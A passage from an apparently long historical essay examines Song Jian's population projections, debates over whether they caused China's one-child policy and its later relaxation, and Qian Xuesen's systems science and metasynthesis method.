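China had about 980 million people in 1980, and multiplying that by 3.31 gives 3.2 billion in 2080. The rest of Song's figure comes from the age structure. About half of all Chinese were under 23, because families had been so large in the 1950s and 1960s, and most of them had not yet had children. Births would therefore have grown faster at first than the table implies, and the population would have passed four billion.

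Song's figure for 2050, at the same fertility, was about three billion. The two figures are consistent, because 38 per cent a generation is about 1.2 per cent a year, and at that rate three billion people become 4.3 billion in thirty years. China Daily's *Song Jian* (2011) instead reports that Song predicted 1.4 billion people in 2000 and four billion as early as 2050. That increase would take growth of 2.1 per cent a year, which three children per woman could not produce. The newspaper probably gave the wrong year for the four billion.

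The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption of three children per woman is weak. The demographer Ma Yingtong (1999) puts China's total fertility rate at 5.81 in 1970 and 2.28 in 1980. Liang Zhongtang, also a demographer and a long-standing critic of the one-child rule, likewise writes that fertility fell from about six to under three in little more than ten years, and that this fall preceded the rule. Fertility in 1980 was already much closer to the critical rate than to three children per woman.

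At 2.3 children per woman, births would have risen by about a quarter over a century instead of more than tripling. The population would still have roughly doubled to two billion, because so many people were young, but that is half of Song's headline figure.

Song's high curve was very unlikely as a forecast for China, even on what people knew in 1980. The population would reach four billion only if fertility rose from 2.3 to 3 and stayed there for a hundred years while China grew richer and moved to the cities. There was still some reason to include the curve, which was a useful warning about compound growth. Fertility had fallen under heavy official pressure and might have bounced back if the pressure had eased. The big generation of the 1960s was also about to reach marrying age, which would have worried any planner. Song's chart included lower curves as well.

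### The optimum population and the way down to it

Song and his colleagues also proposed that China aim for a population of 650 to 700 million in about a hundred years. Ma Yinchu had proposed a similar target in 1957, when it would have kept the population about the same size. By 1980, reaching it would have required the population to shrink by nearly a third.

They reasoned from the food and fresh water that China could supply to each person at a rich country's standard of living. Any such estimate depends on assumptions about farming. With the yields that Qian had promised in 1958, China could have fed almost any number of people. Song's group underestimated what China could produce, though their error was much smaller than Qian's. China's grain harvest has more than doubled since 1980, and 1.4 billion people now eat far better than 980 million did then. They rely partly on imported soybeans,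 so the worry about land had some basis. But the figure of 700 million came from a judgement about how well people should live and on what, not from the equations.

To reach the target, the group wanted fertility to drop to one child per woman by 1985, stay there for 20 to 40 years and then rise again to the replacement rate. A rough calculation shows why they chose a period of about that length. In the 1970s some 22 million Chinese were born each year. If they went on to have one child per woman, they would produce 0.46 times as many children, or about ten million a year. A steady population equals its yearly births multiplied by its life expectancy, which was then about 68 years. Ten million times 68 is 680 million, which is in the middle of the target range.

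The same calculation shows that the plan was risky, because the outcome depended heavily on whether the limit lasted 20 years or 40. If the next generation also had one child per woman, births would fall below five million a year and the population would decline toward about 310 million.

The planners also would not have seen the effects in time to correct them. Song and Yu had proved that a population's time constant, the engineering measure of how slowly a system responds, equals life expectancy. In computer simulations, Mimura and colleagues could not bring Japan to a better balance of ages in 50 years, though they came close in 100. A missile's guidance system corrects its course many times during one flight, but a government that sets fertility too low sees most of the effects only when the smaller generation reaches the age to work and have children.

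### Age and sex

Song's model included ageing, contrary to what critics often say. It counted people at every age, so anyone with the printout could have read off the number of pensioners in 2040. But Song's goal was a total population size, and his plan dealt with the lopsided age structure only by letting fertility rise again decades later.

The Dutch researchers Olsder and Strijbos had been more careful about this. They observed that a planner who cares only about reaching the smaller population quickly can simply cut births to the final level at once and wait one lifetime for everyone already alive to die. They thought this could cause economic and social trouble, so they required people of working age to always make up at least a given share of the population.

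In their simplest example, everyone lives equally long and works for the first half of life, and workers must be at least a third of the population. The planner then has to reduce births in steps, to a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, half a lifetime apart. Song proposed going from more than two children to one in about five years. If he did take his approach from Twente, he left out the minimum share of workers, which would have required a slower reduction.

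By 2012 the demographer Zeng Yi had calculated that if China kept its birth limits, people over 65 would make up 28.6 per cent of the population in 2050 and 37.2 per cent in 2080. Those limits already allowed many rural couples a second child, an exception that Song's original plan did not include.

Song and Yu treated k, the female share of births, as a fact of nature, but sex selection changed it when couples who could have only one child wanted a son. The demographer Wang Feng (2005), in *Can China Afford to Continue Its One-Child Policy?*, counts sex-selective abortion and higher death rates for baby girls among the policy's harms. In 2010 about 118 boys were born for every 100 girls. That lowers k to 0.459 and raises the critical rate from 2.17 to 2.30, because with fewer future mothers, each has to have more children to keep births level. By lowering k, the policy would make the later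 return to replacement harder.

### Bad measurements

China had held no census since 1964 and would not hold another until 1982, so Song had to piece together the age structure and the birth and death rates from partial records. Errors in these estimates probably did little harm to his projections, since over a century, assuming 3 children per woman instead of 2.3 changes the result far more than an error of a few per cent in the starting numbers.

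A worse problem was that feedback control needs accurate measurements, and the policy made later birth data unreliable. Once parents could be fined heavily for a second child, they had a reason to hide the birth, and local officials with quotas to meet had a reason to overlook it. Wang Feng describes the result as the collapse of credible birth reporting. Demographers then had to guess how many children were missing from the statistics, and Zeng found that most of them guessed too high after the 2000 census. They therefore overestimated fertility and future population growth, and underestimated ageing. A planner relying on their work would have kept the birth limit for too long.

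### Families as a control input

Treating β as an input assumes that couples will have as many children as the government chooses. Olsder and Strijbos said they were not concerned with the social and political problems of population management, which was reasonable in a mathematics paper. But Song was recommending a policy, so he needed some explanation of why people had children.

Song's equations left out rural parents' reasons for wanting children, and the force officials would have to use on people who refused to stop at one, including compulsory sterilisation and abortion. About four-fifths of Chinese people lived in the countryside in 1980. Farming couples needed children to work the land and, since most had no pension, to support them in old age. In practice they needed sons, because daughters usually married into another household. In the early 1980s the government broke up the communes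 and gave the land back to families to farm, which made a child's labour more valuable to parents just as officials were telling them to have only one.

The last stage of the plan depended on the same assumption, since fertility was supposed to return to 2.17 when the planners wanted. China now pays people to have children, but in 2025 the total fertility rate was about 0.93, lower than the one child Song had asked for.

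### Liang's alternative

Liang Zhongtang opposed the one-child rule while officials were still drafting it. He had never been to college and had taught himself demography, according to a Marketplace profile. He noticed that China could meet its official goal of keeping the population to about 1.2 billion in 2000 even if rural couples had two children.

His claim is easy to check roughly. The population would grow from 980 million to 1.2 billion in twenty years at 1 per cent a year, and in 1980 it was growing at only about 1.2 per cent. If the four-fifths of couples who lived in the countryside had two children and the rest had one, the average would be 1.8, well below the critical rate, so in the long run the population would shrink even under Liang's rule.

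The danger was the next twenty years, when the large generation of the 1960s would be having its children. Liang wanted that generation to marry later and leave more time between births. In Song's notation, this means changing h and leaving β alone. If the average age of mothers rises gradually by four years over a twenty-year period, births in that period fall by about a fifth, even though each woman still has the same number of children. Song's equations included h from the beginning, but his plan relied almost entirely on changing β.

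In 1984 Liang persuaded leaders in Beijing to let him try a two-child policy in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province. Zeng, who recommended a similar policy for the whole country in 2012, counted more than 8.4 million people in areas where couples had been allowed two children if they had them later. Zeng thought that over twenty years of experience there had proved the policy workable. These areas were not chosen at random, so their results can't show exactly what would have happened elsewhere. But the results are evidence against the idea that limiting nearly every couple to one child was the only way to avoid Song's four billion.

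## Did Song Jian's projections cause the one-child policy?

The weaknesses in Song Jian's model do not settle whether it led China to limit most couples to one child, because a bad forecast can still persuade leaders. In the popular account, the model did lead to the policy. Yi Fuxian, a long-standing critic of the policy, writes in the Taipei Times (2023) that it came about because Song and the economist Tian Xueyuan alarmed the authorities in 1980 by predicting a population of more than 4.2 billion by 2080.

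As far as the published documents show, Song's work did not reach any top leader until February 1980, when the government had already been promoting one-child families for more than a year. But he could still have influenced the change from encouraging couples to stop at one child to the much harsher policy of pressing nearly all of them to do so.

### The order of events

The table shows what the leaders and birth planners did alongside what Song's group was doing at the time. Liang Zhongtang, the demographer behind the two-child trial in Yicheng, reconstructed most of this sequence in 2009 from official documents and his own memories.

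| Date | Leaders and birth planners | Song's group |
|---|---|---|
| February 1978 | Premier Hua Guofeng sets a target of population growth below 1 per cent within three years | |
| June 1978 | A new birth planning group under vice-premier Chen Muhua meets to discuss the target | During the year, Song brings papers on population projection home from Europe |
| October 1978 | The Central Committee's Document 69 encourages "best one, at most two" children | |
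| November 1978 | | Song's colleague Li Guangyuan sits in on a national population conference |
| January 1979 | Birth planners call for economic penalties on second births | |
| June 1979 | Chen Yun wants to allow only one child | |
| December 1979 | Chen Muhua drops "at most two" | Li presents the group's projections at Chengdu |
| February 1980 | Chen Muhua asks at least nine couples in ten to stop at one | Qian Xuesen and others recommend the work to Chen, and newspapers report it |
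| Spring 1980 | The Party holds five forums on population | Song argues for one child for all |
| 25 September 1980 | The Central Committee publishes its Open Letter | |

The policy began with a growth target. In 1978, Hua became the first premier to put a birth planning target in his annual report, and Chen Muhua concluded that meeting it would take new policies. Official histories say that her group came up with "best one, at most two" at its meeting of 26–28 June. Liang could not find the original papers, and suspects that the group added the phrase later, while writing its report. The group took nearly three months to write the report, and the Central Committee took more than another month to issue it. Liang thinks this unusual delay may mean that some leaders disagreed or hesitated. The formula was already official policy fourteen months before Song's group showed its projections to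 the demographers at Chengdu.

Officials tightened the birth policy quickly. Liang dates the one-child policy from the national meeting of January 1979. Before then, he argues, the government only urged people to have fewer children, and afterwards it punished those who did not. He draws this line too sharply, since *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* describes officials putting heavy pressure on women to have abortions from the early 1970s. But the same article's figures support his date. Doctors sterilised 2.51 million women in 1978 and 5.29 million in 1979, and abortions rose from 5.39 million to 7.86 million. Enforcement had clearly changed well before anyone in Beijing was reading about Song.

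The top leaders endorsed the change one after another. In April 1979 Li Xiannian, one of the Party's vice-chairmen, asked officials to encourage couples to have only one child. On 1 June Chen Yun said he would be stricter than "best one, at most two" and allow only one, and that the leaders should expect people to curse them for cutting off family lines. In October Deng Xiaoping told British visitors that China was rewarding couples who promised to stop at one.

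On 18 December Chen Muhua told birth planners from across the country that the "at most two" limit no longer applied. By 2 February 1980 her goal was for 95 per cent of urban couples and 90 per cent of rural couples to have only one child, so that the population would stay at about 1.2 billion in 2000. Because four-fifths of the population lived in the countryside, this meant roughly 91 per cent of all couples.

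Song had given his foreign papers to Li Guangyuan, an engineer in his group, who went to the statistics bureau and the public security ministry for data. When Li asked to join the November 1978 conference, the organiser, Liu Zheng of People's University, let him listen but gave him no papers. Liu, China's leading demographer, did not see why a mathematical engineer should attend.

Li did much better at Chengdu a year later. Liang was in the audience and remembers him announcing that a computer could print a hundred-year projection in under an hour. The head of the government's birth planning office listened from the platform, visibly delighted.

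In early February 1980, Qian Xuesen and the economist Xu Dixin each wrote to Chen Muhua about the work, and she replied at the end of the month. On 14 February, Beijing's newspapers carried a report about the projections from the state news agency, Xinhua. On 18 February, Wang Zhen, another vice-premier, wrote about population to Hu Jiwei of the *People's Daily*. On 7 March, the paper printed an article by Song, Tian, Li and their colleague Yu Jingyuan on how large China's population should be.

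The Party Secretariat then had the Central Committee's General Office organise the five forums in the leadership compound in Beijing. In September Hua told the legislature that couples should have one child everywhere except in thinly populated minority areas. The Open Letter to members of the Party and its Youth League followed. According to the journal *Population Research*, the *People's Daily* printed it the next day under a headline calling on all these members to have only one child.

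### Greenhalgh's case for Song

Greenhalgh, who has argued most fully for Song's influence, starts with what Mao did to the social sciences. In the *Science* article reprinted by UC Irvine, she says sociology and demography were "essentially demolished" while most defence scientists could keep working. So when Deng and his colleagues wanted advice on population, the missile engineers had computers, advanced mathematics and foreign contacts, and the demographers had very little.

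Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* (2008) describes three groups that competed to define the population problem. Liu Zheng's Marxist statisticians thought population had grown out of balance with the economy, and wanted to correct the imbalance with some regard for the social consequences. Liang belonged to a smaller group of Marxist humanists, who worried about what a harsh limit on births would do to peasants. Song's engineers treated population as a system to steer toward a numerical target.

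This difference mattered because if leaders saw the problem as an imbalance, they could reasonably argue about how fast to correct it and who should bear the burden. But if they accepted that China should have about 700 million people in a century, and that Song's model was right, the number of children per couple followed from a calculation. *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (Greenhalgh 2003) argues that scientists constructed both the "population crisis" and its "only solution" in this way. Their numbers and charts made a political choice look like an objective fact.

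Song also had the standing and the sponsors to get a hearing from top leaders. Marketplace summarises Greenhalgh as saying that he already had their trust as a weapons scientist and that his computer projections "wowed" the audience at important meetings. Qian wrote to Chen Muhua, senior figures at the Academy of Sciences supported the work, and Wang Zhen recommended it to Chen Yun. Some leaders still had doubts, including Hu Yaobang, who ran the Secretariat, and Zhao Ziyang, the next premier, who questioned whether a one-child limit was feasible. In Greenhalgh's account, Song won over many of the policymakers at a secret meeting in April 1980. Her publisher says the book documents how a few aerospace engineers "hijacked" the policymaking process.

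The early dates weaken this argument less than they weaken the popular story, because Greenhalgh is explaining a policy of "one-child-for-virtually-all," as she calls it in *Missile Science, Population Science*, and "best one, at most two" was a different policy.

Some of the best evidence for her view comes from Liang, who rejects it. He recalls that a second team making computer projections, from Xi'an Jiaotong University, sent a representative to Chengdu who made far less impression than Li. Liang attributes this partly to Li's livelier manner and partly to his institute's being in Beijing and belonging to the missile ministry. The two teams offered the same kind of calculation, and the one with political connections got the attention, as one would expect if prestige and sponsors decided whose science the leaders heard.

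### The case against

Liang does not think any of this caused the policy. He thinks Song's group at most publicised and defended a policy that leaders had already adopted, and he writes that by February 1980 it could no longer be reversed.

He also considers whether Liu Zheng was the source. In March 1979, Liu and two colleagues wrote a report that recommended encouraging one child and prohibiting a third. But Document 69 had been issued five months earlier, and the report did not object to second children. Liu told Liang in the early 1990s that he had published the report to stop a rumour that the one-child policy was his idea.

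Among the politicians, Liang credits Chen Muhua, and thinks she may have taken the idea from Chen Yun, her old superior in economic planning. His evidence is a letter of 18 February 1980, in which Wang Zhen wrote that Chen Yun had made population the starting point of economic planning some years earlier and had wanted two years of publicity for having only one child. Officials often credited their seniors out of politeness, so Wang may have exaggerated how early Chen Yun had the idea. But Wang was one of Song's most important sponsors, and he evidently did not think Song was promoting something new. Song was still willing to print the letter in a volume of his own writings.

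The official goal of the policy also changed twice, while the policy itself stayed much the same. Chen Muhua first presented it as a way to bring growth below 1 per cent by 1980. In August 1979 she said it was needed to reach zero growth by 2000, and in February 1980 to keep the population to about 1.2 billion. Song's optimum population then gave the leaders another reason to do what they were already doing. As Liang had noticed, the goal of 1.2 billion did not require one child per couple. When Song and others reworked the projections with the 1982 census, they found that a one-child limit would lead to a population of only 1.06 billion in 2000.

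If Song did not give leaders the idea, one explanation is their impatience for economic growth, which Whyte (2015) describes in *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy*. The Great Leap and the Cultural Revolution had badly damaged the Party's authority, and Deng's generation hoped to repair it by raising living standards. Income per person rises if the economy grows faster or the population grows more slowly. In 1978 nobody knew whether the economic reforms would work, but the government had just halved the birth rate in a decade by putting pressure on families. More pressure must have seemed the safer way to raise incomes. Whyte says that Song's projections gave this planned campaign a "supposedly scientific justification".

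The demographers Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang (2013) also conclude, in *Population, Policy, and Politics*, that the idea came from leaders within the Party and that the scientists offered evidence to support it. Daniel Goodkind disagrees with them about nearly everything else in this history, but he agrees on this. His earlier account, in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (2017), was close to the popular story. He wrote that policymakers enacted the one-child rule in 1979 to avoid the three billion people that Song and Li projected for 2050, but the publication he cites for the projection is from 1980, the year after the rule. In *If Science Had Come First* (2018), he compared Song's group to expert witnesses for a government already determined to impose the limit.

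This comparison supports Greenhalgh's argument more than it seems to, because the testimony of a prosecutor's expert can determine whether the jury convicts, even though the expert does not decide to bring the case.

The witnesses to this dispute have their own interests. Liang opposed the one-child rule from the start and spent decades trying to replace it, so he has reason to present it as an automatic bureaucratic response with no science behind it. *The Historical Periods of China's Population Policy* (2015) warns that his work mixes policy argument with historical analysis. Greenhalgh relied partly on insiders' memories, and people who had lost an argument to Song may have remembered him as more powerful than he was.

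Liang also reads too much into the February letters, which he thinks show that Chen Muhua had not heard of Song's work before 1980. The head of her office had listened to Li with delight in December 1979 and could easily have told her about the work. Chen Muhua dropped "at most two" in a speech that same month, so Li may have encouraged her. But he can't have influenced the penalties of January 1979 or what Chen Yun said that June.

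### What Song may have changed

A compromise view is that Song did not originate the policy but led leaders to adopt it faster, apply it more broadly and have more confidence in it. The evidence differs for each of these effects.

There is little sign that Song sped up the policy. Hua had set a three-year deadline before Song went to Helsinki, and sterilisations had already doubled by the end of 1979. Song wanted fertility down to one child per woman by 1985, which was extremely fast, but the people he advised were already in a hurry.

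Chen Muhua set a target of covering 91 per cent of couples at about the time Qian was writing to her, and nearly two weeks before the newspapers reported the projections. Song's projections could therefore have extended the policy to less than a tenth of the country's couples. But a target in a vice-premier's speech is not a settled decision, and if the leaders had settled everything by February, it is odd that the Secretariat then held five forums.

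Unlike Liang, Tian Xueyuan credits the forums with proposing the one-child policy. Tian, who attended them, writes that the Secretariat commissioned them and that he drafted the report on them. In a newspaper interview in October 2015, he recalled that 63 people formally attended, including central officials, natural scientists and social scientists. He said they agreed that China had to control its population growth vigorously and should encourage couples to have one child. They also tried to anticipate the problems this would cause, and he thought the discussion had been fairly thorough.

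Tian was not a neutral secretary, because he had written the March article with Song. The report he drafted for the Secretariat is the clearest route by which the group's ideas could have entered the policy. Tian also had a reason to remember the forums as decisive and the debate as careful.

According to Tian, the participants meant the limit to apply for a single generation, about 25 years and never more than 30. In her 1979 speeches, Chen Muhua had looked ahead only to 2000, so the longer period may have come from the scientists. It is close to the 20 to 40 years in Song's plan. But Liu Zheng's demographers could also have suggested it, since a generation is an obvious unit for thinking about births.

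The Open Letter supports the same conclusion. In it, the Central Committee warned that at the current rate of 2.2 children per couple, China would have 1.3 billion people in twenty years and more than 1.5 billion in forty. Song's group made projections of this kind, so the leaders were using such work by September. But they based their public case on a realistic fertility rate and left out the projection of four billion people, though it may have influenced them privately.

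Song most likely did increase the leaders' confidence. Until 1980 the birth planners had a target and a slogan, but opponents could ask why a two-child limit would not be enough. After Song's projections, supporters could answer that the country's best missile scientists had done the calculation. Few politicians could check it, and anyone who preferred Liu's or Liang's milder proposals now seemed to be disputing mathematics. This fits both Greenhalgh's description of a broken logjam and Goodkind's of an expert witness, which are fairly close on this point.

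It is harder to say whether anyone changed his mind. Hu and Zhao are the most likely to have done so, since they reportedly had doubts before the forums and the policy went ahead. But they may have stopped objecting without being persuaded.

China would very probably have had a one-child campaign in 1980 even if Song had kept working on missiles. The campaign might have had more exceptions for farmers from the beginning, though this is a guess. Even *Challenging Myths* admits that the record of how the leaders decided is still unclear.

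### The retreat of 1981–1984

The leaders' next actions are better evidence of what they had believed. On 10 September 1981, less than a year after the Open Letter, Hu Yaobang's Secretariat met to consider relaxing the limit in the countryside, where families were farming for themselves again and wanted children to help. The Secretariat proposed two options: allow all rural couples to have a second child, or allow only those whose first was a girl.

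The provincial Party secretaries objected when they met that December. Nearly all wanted strict control, and none spoke for relaxation. The birth planning bureaucracy also objected. The leaders gave up the first option and adopted the second in a disguised form. Their directive of early 1982 allowed a second child to rural couples with "real difficulties", which privately meant having a daughter. The birth planners had insisted on the vague wording because they thought mentioning daughters would encourage the preference for sons. Many local officials then used the vagueness to refuse to approve second children.

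The worst coercion came after this supposed relaxation. In 1983 doctors carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations, and inserted 17.8 million intrauterine devices. The Secretariat met twice in early 1984 and insisted that the policy be reasonable, acceptable to the public and workable for officials. It then told the birth planning commission, in an internal notice that Liang quotes, that most rural couples with one daughter should gradually be allowed another child, but that officials should not publicise this. It added that allowing two children would not be very dangerous in the long run, so long as officials really did prevent third births.

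That last remark is hard to reconcile with a belief that one child for all was the only way out. If Song had convinced the Secretariat of this in 1980, the conviction lasted less than four years. Song had not lost favour, since he was on his way to becoming a State Councillor when the leaders dropped the most distinctive part of his advice. They still believed that the state had to limit births, but they had believed this since the early 1970s and had not got the idea from Song or any other rocket scientist.

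Song had planned for fertility to fall to one child per woman by 1985, but it was about 2.7 that year in the series Goodkind uses. One cause was a 1980 marriage law that effectively let couples marry earlier than the 1970s campaign had allowed. The average age at first marriage fell by about two years, and Goodkind cites an estimate that fertility in 1981–1986 would otherwise have been at least 15 per cent lower. He thinks authorities mistakenly assumed that late marriage no longer mattered once each couple had only one child. Liang had instead recommended later marriages and more children.

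It took until about 1992 for every province to write the daughter exception into its rules. Liang reports official figures showing that in 2007 about 36 per cent of the population lived under a plain one-child rule, and 53 per cent lived in provinces that allowed a second child after a girl. Roughly half of the couples in those provinces would have a boy first and have to stop. Together with the 36 per cent, they bring the share of the population still limited to one child to about 62 per cent.

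### Why the limit lasted until 2016

Other areas besides Yicheng also tried a milder policy. Riley (2017), in *The Experiment of Eight Million People*, traces two-child pilots in Yicheng in Shanxi, Jiuquan in Gansu, Chengde in Hebei and Enshi in Hubei. The pilots began in 1984–1985 and ran for some thirty years, allowing couples a second child if they followed rules on timing. Riley finds several moments when the leadership seemed close to extending this policy nationwide. Each time before 2015 it rejected the idea, and sometimes it cut the number of pilot areas.

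The pilots' supporters overstated how strongly the results showed that a gentler rule could produce equally low fertility. Goodkind, drawing on fieldwork by Yan Wei and Li Zhang, points out that Yicheng's birth rate had been below its province's average since the 1940s and that its officials were highly coercive too. A sceptical leader could have said that the county would have had few births under almost any rule. Still, nothing in Yicheng supported the fear that allowing two children per couple would bring back rapid population growth.

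Central policymakers' fear that births would shoot up if they loosened the rules kept the limit in place more than any of Song's projections did. They also gave local officials strong reasons to keep enforcing it. From 1991, an official who missed his birth targets could lose his job even if he had done everything else well. In many provinces, couples who broke the rules owed two or three years' pay. Fertility fell from 2.2 births per woman in 1990 to below 1.8 by 1995.

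Demographers still argue about why fertility fell. Whyte and most of his colleagues credit economic growth, while Goodkind credits the penalties. He notes that China reached 1.5 children per woman when it was much poorer than its neighbours had been at the same rate. Vietnam, which had a two-child limit and far lighter fines, stayed close to two. The leaders could not easily learn from the decline, because it could mean either that couples no longer wanted more children or that the birth limits were working.

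The government's statistics encouraged the second reading. In the late 1990s the birth planning commission sponsored a study which found that birth planning had prevented 338 million births since 1970. The researchers drew a straight line through the birth rates of 1950–1970 and assumed that the country would have stayed on it without birth planning. Officials later raised the figure to 400 million, and some attributed all of it to the one-child rule. Whyte and colleagues call this "entirely bogus", since birth rates fell much faster than the line in sixteen countries that started at about the same level. Goodkind used the same sixteen countries to calculate that China's population in 2015 would have been 520 million larger if its fertility had followed theirs.

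A group of scholars began campaigning for change in 2001 and sent the government formal proposals in 2004 and 2009. The leaders acted only after the birth planning commission lost its independence in a 2013 merger with the health ministry. That year they allowed couples to have a second child if either partner was an only child. Officials expected one to two million extra births, but fewer than 15 per cent of eligible couples applied. In October 2015, after more than a year of low uptake, the Party announced that every couple could have two children.

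In *The End of China's One-Child Policy*, Wang Feng, Gu and Cai (2016) say they think the policy ended at least a decade too late, and they blame some fellow academics for misinforming the government. Goodkind instead criticizes those who campaigned against the policy. He suggests that they might have succeeded sooner if they had stopped telling officials that it had achieved little, and told them that it had worked so well that couples no longer wanted more than one child. Nobody can test this now, but when Tian Xueyuan made a similarly tactful argument in the *People's Daily* in 2009, writing that the thirty years intended for the policy were up, the leaders still took another six years to end it.

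## Qian Xuesen's systems science in the Party's thinking

Qian Xuesen argued from the late 1970s until his death in 2009 that the methods engineers had used to build missiles could help the Party run the whole country. Song Jian's population model was one application of this idea. The idea's influence is hard to trace because no single decision depended on it.

The one direct statement from a top leader comes from Hu Jintao, the Party's general secretary from 2002 to 2012, who visited Qian at home in January 2008. According to the official news report, Hu said he had read Qian's work on systems engineering as a student at the Central Party School in the early 1980s. He praised it for considering complex problems as a whole, and connected it with his own policy of balanced development. Hu probably had read the work, because politeness to a frail man of 96 did not require him to say where and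 when he had read it.

### From guidance to management

Qian's book *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954) is about machines that use feedback to correct themselves. He worked through the cases in which this goes wrong. If a correction takes effect late, for example, the controller keeps correcting after the error has gone, and the machine swings back and forth.

Gu Jihuan, Qian's secretary for more than twenty years, singles out another problem in the book: how to build a reliable system from unreliable parts. If three parts vote and each gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time, provided the parts fail independently. Voting doesn't help if heat makes all three fail together.

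Song Yurong and Lü Chengdong quote Qian as saying that he took up cybernetics because China would one day stand up and need the newest science to industrialise quickly. He may have believed this, but he also needed a new subject because he had no security clearance. His book on cybernetics does not propose using it to steer a society. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who named the field in 1948, doubted that anyone could do so, partly because social statistics rarely cover a long enough period under constant conditions.

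Qian drew the management side of his systems science from the missile programme. On 27 September 1978 he and two colleagues, Xu Guozhi and Wang Shouyun, published an article in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* that presented systems engineering as a technique for organising and managing. They defined a system as a whole that is made of interacting parts, has a particular function and belongs to a larger system. A missile programme starts with a broad requirement, such as a range and a payload, and has to turn it into thousands of separate jobs whose results fit together. No one person can do this, so the missile academy had a general design department that, without making any parts itself, decided what each part had to achieve and settled conflicts between the teams.

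Gu's story about the Dongfeng-2 shows why such a department is useful. In June 1964, shortly before the launch, hot weather affected the fuel, and the chief designer reported that the missile would fall short of the target area. Most of the engineers wanted to add propellant, but the tanks had almost no room left. A young lieutenant, Wang Yongzhi, proposed removing 600 kilograms of alcohol to make the missile lighter. Qian had him go through the calculation and then told the chief designer to do it. The range depends on the whole rocket, including its weight, so someone considering only the engine could wrongly conclude that the missile needed more fuel.

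Early in 1979 Qian and the economist Wu Jiapei extended the argument to what they called social engineering. This was a much bigger step than the one from missiles to factories. Missile designers know what their customer wants, but the people in a national plan disagree about its purpose and, unlike missile parts, change their behaviour once they hear of it.

### Open complex giant systems

Qian came to accept much of this objection. From January 1986 he ran a regular seminar on systems theory at an institute of the space ministry. Its main result was a paper he wrote with Yu Jingyuan, who had helped Song Jian build his population model, and Dai Ruwei, a computer scientist. The paper appeared in the first 1990 issue of *Nature Journal*, the Shanghai monthly that had once reported on children said to read with their ears.

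The paper introduced the concept of an "open complex giant system". A system is giant if it has an enormous number of parts. A gas is giant but simple, because its molecules are of only a few kinds and all interact in the same way, so a physicist can calculate its pressure from averages. A complex giant system has many kinds of parts, arranged in layers, and the relations between them vary and change, so averages lose most of what matters. It is open if it exchanges energy, materials or information with its surroundings. Qian's examples included the brain, the human body, a country's geography and society. Ma Ainai, a geographer at Peking University who admired Qian and corresponded with him, writes that Qian put society in a class of its own as an especially complex case.

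Qian concluded that the usual scientific method fails on such systems. JPRS's *Science & Technology, China, S&T Policy* (1991), a volume from the American government's translation service, includes an account of his views that the *People's Daily* printed on 31 December 1990. He traced the usual method to the English philosopher Francis Bacon and described it as dividing a problem into smaller and smaller pieces until each can be solved. With very complex questions, he said, this loses whatever is important. He was equally critical of people who thought they had found one theory that explained all complexity. Foreign researchers had noticed the problem too, but he thought they lacked "Marxist wisdom". Chinese scientists, in his view, had the advantage of Mao Zedong's thought, whose crux was to understand an issue as a whole and grasp its vital points.

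The sound idea here is that a system can behave in ways that can't be seen in its parts. Studying one car won't reveal a traffic jam, and an economy can behave in ways that none of its firms intended. But this idea isn't new. Engineers and biologists have always put things back together after taking them apart, as Qian's own missile designers did. Calling society an "open complex giant system" also doesn't help anyone predict what it will do next.

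Qian was more careful about prediction than many of his followers. Ma quotes him as saying that people can make only fairly short-term forecasts for systems of this kind, and then have to observe again and adjust the method. Song's population projections extended about ninety years beyond what this sensible rule allows. Qian had recommended those projections and Yu had worked on them, but neither man made a point of the conflict, if he noticed it.

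The theory also gave Qian a reason to take weak evidence seriously. In the same *People's Daily* account, he said he had been working with the physicist Chen Nengkuan on cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen at room temperature. Laboratories around the world had mostly failed to repeat the 1989 experiment. Qian said that a Chinese test had found the effect, and that something strange deserved research even if it occurred only once or twice. He argued that complex things go beyond our simple understanding. He used the same argument for paranormal research, though it can excuse almost any failed experiment.

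### How metasynthesis works

Governments had to make decisions about open complex giant systems even if theory could not predict them. Qian proposed doing this through metasynthesis, a procedure for combining expert judgement with data and computer models. *Qian Xuesen's Contemporary System of Science and Technology and Meta-synthesis* (2001) divides metasynthesis into a method and a "hall", proposed by Qian early in 1992, in which experts use the method together. Ma describes the hall as a single problem-solving system of people and machines, with three main components: a group of experts, a store of statistics and documents, and computers.

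Qian described the method as going "from qualitative to quantitative". According to Ma, he had first talked of combining the two, but decided that people who did this usually forced the question into a formula they already had. He wanted them to start with what experienced people believed about the problem and develop the quantitative analysis from that.

The 1990 paper's main economic example was food prices. From 1979 the state paid farmers more for their crops but kept prices low in the cities, and the treasury covered the difference. This cost grew as harvests grew. The question was whether the state should raise city prices, and what to do about wages if it did.

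Here is a much simplified version with invented figures. Each year the state buys 100 million tonnes of grain at 400 yuan a tonne and sells it in the cities at 300, so it loses 10 billion yuan. Charging 400 would eliminate the loss. An economist on the panel points out that each of 200 million city people would then pay 50 yuan more a year, and expects trouble unless their wages rise too. If the state pays four-fifths of the compensation, it spends 8 billion yuan and its net saving is 2 billion.

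Employers pay the other fifth. An industry specialist says employers will raise the price of factory goods to cover it. A farming specialist adds that farmers buy those goods and will want more for their grain. If the state has to pay farmers 5 per cent more, or 20 yuan a tonne, that costs another 2 billion yuan and cancels the saving.

So far this is expert opinion and arithmetic. The 5 per cent was a guess, so the staff look up what happened after earlier price rises. Suppose the records show 2 per cent. The staff run the computer model again with that figure, and the result is that the state would save 1.2 billion yuan. The panel then uses the model to test raising prices over several years, or compensating only poorer families. The experts criticise the results, change the model and run it again until they trust the answer, and then the leaders choose.

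This is a reasonable way to make policy, similar to what economic advisers do in many countries, and it would have improved several decisions of the 1950s. The computer helps most when one effect causes another, as with the farmers, because people are bad at following such chains in their heads. But policymakers can't use the model to decide whether 1.2 billion yuan is worth a year of angry shoppers, or whose anger should count.

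The procedure's weakest point is that it also stops when the experts agree. Combining experts' judgements, like combining the three unreliable parts in *Engineering Cybernetics*, helps only if their errors are independent. The experts at the 1957 meeting on the Sanmenxia dam all knew what the government wanted to hear. Better computers would probably have helped them make a more detailed case for the dam.

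Some of Qian's followers also made the quantitative half too flexible to be wrong. Ma offers a general equation for geography:

y = a₀ · x₁^a₁ · x₂^a₂ · … · xₙ^aₙ

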